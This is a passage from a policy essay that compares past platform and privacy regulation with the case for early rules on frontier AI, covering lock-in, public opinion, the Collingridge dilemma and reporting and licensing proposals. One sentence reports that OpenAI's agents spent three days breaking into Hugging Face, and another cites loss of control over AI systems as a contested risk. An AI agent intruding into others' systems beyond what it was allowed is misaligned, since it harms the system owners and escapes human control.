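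Chander contrasts this with other countries. Before Japan amended its copyright law in 2009, running a search engine there risked breaking it, so Google and Yahoo kept their search servers abroad. In Sweden, prosecutors charged a churchgoer for posting information about fellow parishioners on a website without their consent, including that one had injured her foot. The EU's highest court confirmed in 2003 that European privacy law applied to her site.

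Bradford (2024), in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, denies that regulation explains why Europe produced no equivalent of Google. Her best evidence is the timing. Google dates from 1998 and Facebook from 2004, but in her account Europe regulated the digital economy lightly until 2010, when the European Commission opened its first antitrust investigation of Google. She offers four other explanations:

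- European companies had to expand across 24 official languages and many sets of national laws.
- They relied more on cautious banks than on venture capital.
- Harsh bankruptcy laws discouraged people from taking risks.
- Immigration rules made it harder to recruit foreign talent.

Bradford understates how strict European law was before 2010. She compares an EU directive of 2000 to Section 230, but the directive protected a company hosting illegal material only until the company knew about it. Kenneth Zeran asked an American court to adopt roughly the same rule in his case against AOL, and he lost. The Swedish prosecution also took place in the years she calls lightly regulated.

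Chander's examples show that law could be a burden, but not that it decided which companies succeeded. In 2006 Facebook introduced its News Feed, which sent people's activity to their friends without asking them first. Chander doubts that a European company could have done this, because European law required "unambiguous" consent before a company processed personal data. Yet Facebook offered the News Feed in Europe too. He also describes how Netflix let customers share their viewing on Facebook in every country where it operated except the United States, one of 45, where a 1988 law protected video rental records. That law blocked a feature, but both companies kept growing.

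It is hard to choose between the two accounts because the United States differs from Europe and Japan in so many ways. Bradford admits that she can't easily measure how much each of her four causes contributed. One of them, the variety of national laws, is partly a matter of regulation, though it is an argument for uniform rules, not for having none.

Studies of one law before and after it took effect are more informative. Bradford cites a 2022 study which found that many apps left Google's app store after the EU's GDPR came into force, and concluded that the law had substantially reduced innovation. She objects that some of those apps may have been copies of others, but accepts that the GDPR is harder on small companies than on large ones.

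Meta's experience also provides some evidence that a large platform can survive limits on tracking. In April 2021 Apple began asking iPhone users whether each app could track them, which was close to the choice Do Not Track had promised. Meta said the change would cost it billions of dollars a year, and its share price fell 26 percent in February 2022. The company survived and later spent heavily on AI, but we can't infer that Facebook would have survived the same rule in 2006, when it was two years old.

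Even Chander, whose research Google helped to fund, accepts that there was "a price to be paid" for weak privacy protection and limited liability. It was reasonable in 1996 to protect young companies from lawsuits over their users' posts, though the courts may have extended that protection too far. Leaving adults' privacy unregulated looks like a mistake, at least once the companies were large. The FTC had asked for a privacy law in 2000, and by 2012 Google and Facebook could easily have afforded to comply with one. Blumenthal's claim therefore holds for privacy but is much weaker for speech.

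### How alike are AI and social media?

*Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* (Appel, 2024) compares generative AI and social media feature by feature. Both record what users do, learn their preferences and make decisions that outsiders find hard to explain. Appel concludes that the two differ mostly in degree. But she was writing about content moderation, so we can infer little from her conclusion about models that can hack or help make weapons. The table covers the features that matter most for the timing of rules.

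| Feature | Platforms, 2005–2016 | Frontier AI | Effect on the case for early rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of content | Mostly users | The developer's model | Stronger |
| Concentration | Young companies became dominant | Several developers were already giants | Stronger for the largest developers |
| Pace of change | Rapid growth in users | New abilities from one model to the next | Stronger for testing, weaker for detailed rules |
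| Harm | Mostly gradual | Gradual, but possibly also sudden | Stronger if sudden harm is likely enough |
| Lock-in | Strong, because users stay where their friends are | Weak for most models, strong once anyone can download one | Mixed |

A social network passes messages between people, whereas a chatbot answers users itself. Developers also tend to moderate an answer before anyone sees it, while platforms usually act after a user posts. This gives developers more control. A rule about a model's answers also restricts citizens' speech less directly than a rule about their posts. However, Appel points out that people may not notice when a model withholds something. Outside researchers therefore need access to models to find problems that users of a social network might have spotted themselves.

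The political dispute over speech could easily return with AI. CSIS warns that regulating content would probably destroy any bipartisan agreement on AI. Appel reports no evidence that social media platforms were biased against conservatives, but several studies have found that chatbots lean left. This risk is a good reason to keep rules about hacking and weapons in separate bills from rules about what chatbots may say.

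Carlton and Neikrie attribute the concentration of AI development to the cost of computing power and data. That weakens Chander's argument for restraint, which concerned start-ups that a single lawsuit could put out of business. Google, Meta and Microsoft were among the world's largest companies when ChatGPT appeared. His argument still applies to small businesses that build products on other companies' models.

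Despite the concentration at home, American rules also might not reach every frontier developer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent among the companies with frontier models that year. Governor Gavin Newsom had asked for the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047.

### How fast things change, and how badly they could go wrong

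Facebook reached a billion users in 2012, eight years after it started. The harm it could do grew largely with its audience, which was easy to measure, but an AI model can become more dangerous by gaining an ability that nobody notices until they test for it.

AI capabilities can advance quickly. Bommasani and colleagues cite an international scientific report from early 2025 in which most experts agreed that models could not independently carry out long projects, such as several days of programming. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents spent three days breaking into Hugging Face. Such rapid change makes detailed rules outdated, as officials have warned since 1997, but it also makes a year's delay more harmful than it was with social networks.

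The same international report separates well-established harms from those for which the evidence is growing but unclear. The first group includes fraud, fake intimate images, biased decisions and privacy violations. These resemble platform harms, so experience with platforms is a fairly good guide to them. The second group includes AI-assisted biological attacks and loss of control over AI systems. Some experts thought such dangers were decades away, while others thought society-wide harm could come within months.

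Experience with platforms offers little guidance on the second group. Congress could still prevent much of the later harm by passing a privacy law after ten years of data collection, but it could not undo a pandemic. Some harms linked to platforms are also irreversible, such as deaths in Myanmar or a teenager's suicide, but a single mistake by a platform was very unlikely to kill as many people as a pandemic.

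### Do early choices lock in?

Bommasani and colleagues use the early internet to argue that design choices are hard to reverse. Its builders designed it for a small community of users who trusted one another. By 1976 researchers were already warning about computer security, and had documented 339 computer-related crimes from 1974 with an average loss of $544,000. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris released a program meant to count the machines on the internet. It spread out of his control and compromised 5 to 10 percent of them within a day. Morris was convicted, but the weaknesses remained as the internet became commercial.

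The history shows that early warnings can go unheeded, but frontier models are easier to change than the internet. Millions of machines have to follow the same internet protocols, so no single company can fix those protocols. A developer can retrain or replace its own model, and Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that developers can test AI in isolation and have more control over its release. The comparison with the internet works better for open-weight models, because a developer can't recall copies others have already downloaded. It may also fit AI agents from different companies once they depend on shared ways of communicating.

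Platforms also became hard to change because people stayed on Facebook, where their friends were, and advertising gave the company a continuing reason to collect data. Chatbots do not usually connect users to one another, so a dissatisfied user can switch more easily. In late 2024 Appel found that the leading AI companies mostly relied on subscriptions. If they come to depend on advertising, they will have the same incentive platforms had to collect more data, and a privacy law will be harder to pass.

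### What the public thought

In 2015, 71 percent of Americans told the Pew Research Center that technology companies had a positive effect on the country. Democrats (74 percent) and Republicans (72 percent) barely differed. Respondents were judging the companies rather than the government's policy towards them, but their approval meant that politicians felt little pressure to act. By 2019 the overall figure had fallen to 50 percent, according to Pew's *Americans have become much less positive about tech companies’ impact*. Republican approval fell furthest, to 44 percent (UPI 2019).

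AI developers never had this goodwill. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians in which 48 percent were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38 percent were optimistic or excited. Three years later, two-thirds of voters in NBC's midterm exit poll expected AI to do society more harm than good. The polls are not strictly comparable, because Pew asked about companies and the others asked about the technology, but the difference is probably too large for wording alone to explain.

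Officials who held back from regulating platforms in 2015 therefore faced little public demand for regulation, whereas officials who hold back on AI now face a worried public. This makes restraint harder to defend politically, but it doesn't show which rules would work. Public discontent also may not produce a law. In 2018, 55 percent of Americans told Pew that technology companies had too much power, yet Congress has still not passed a general privacy law.

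### When to wait and when not to

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma in controlling technology. While a technology is new, officials can change its course fairly easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, too much depends on it for change to be easy. ITIF cites the uncertainty as a reason to wait. It warns that regulating AI too early could have a "massive" economic cost, though it gives no estimate.

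Whether officials should adopt a safety rule now or wait depends on its cost and on the likelihood and size of the harm it would prevent. Suppose, using invented figures, that a rule would cost developers $100 million a year and that officials will know in three years whether they need it. Adopting it now would waste $300 million if it proves unnecessary. Suppose also that, without the rule, there is a 1 percent chance of an accident causing $10 billion of damage in those three years. The expected loss from waiting is $100 million, so waiting is cheaper. If the accident would cause $100 billion of damage, the expected loss is $1 billion and officials should act now. The result depends heavily on the 1 percent estimate, and experts disagree about that probability.

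The calculation also assumes that officials can repeal an unnecessary rule. Bad early rules can last, as Bommasani and colleagues show with tobacco. The first federal regulation, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on cigarette packs that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Weak federal rules then overrode stronger state efforts. An early AI law that permanently displaced state laws could do similar damage if its own requirements proved too weak.

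Waiting to regulate makes the most sense when harm would be gradual and repairable, or when a rule depends on technical details that will soon change, as a fixed threshold of computing power does. It also makes sense for political speech, where legislators disagree about the goal.

Restraint makes less sense when officials are waiting for evidence that only the companies have. Tobacco companies publicly emphasised doubt about the harm of smoking even though their own research had confirmed it. Bommasani and colleagues stress that they are not accusing AI developers of the same motives. More than two years before the public understood what had happened, Facebook knew that Cambridge Analytica held its users' data. Officials learned little about such practices during the years of restraint, because no law made the companies disclose them.

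The dilemma is therefore a poor argument against requiring incident reports, outside testing and whistleblower protection. These duties cost little compared with what the largest developers spend, and they produce the evidence that officials say they need. ITIF wants the government to identify specific harms before it regulates, and mandatory reports would help it do so.

Licensing is harder to judge. A licence could prevent an irreversible accident, but a badly designed one could hold back useful models for years, and officials have no agreed test of when a model is safe enough. Congress could start with reporting and testing, and the same law could require licences if independent tests showed, for example, that a model gave novices substantial help in making a biological weapon. That trigger would not need a second vote, unlike the Clinton White House's promise to reconsider its privacy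 policy.
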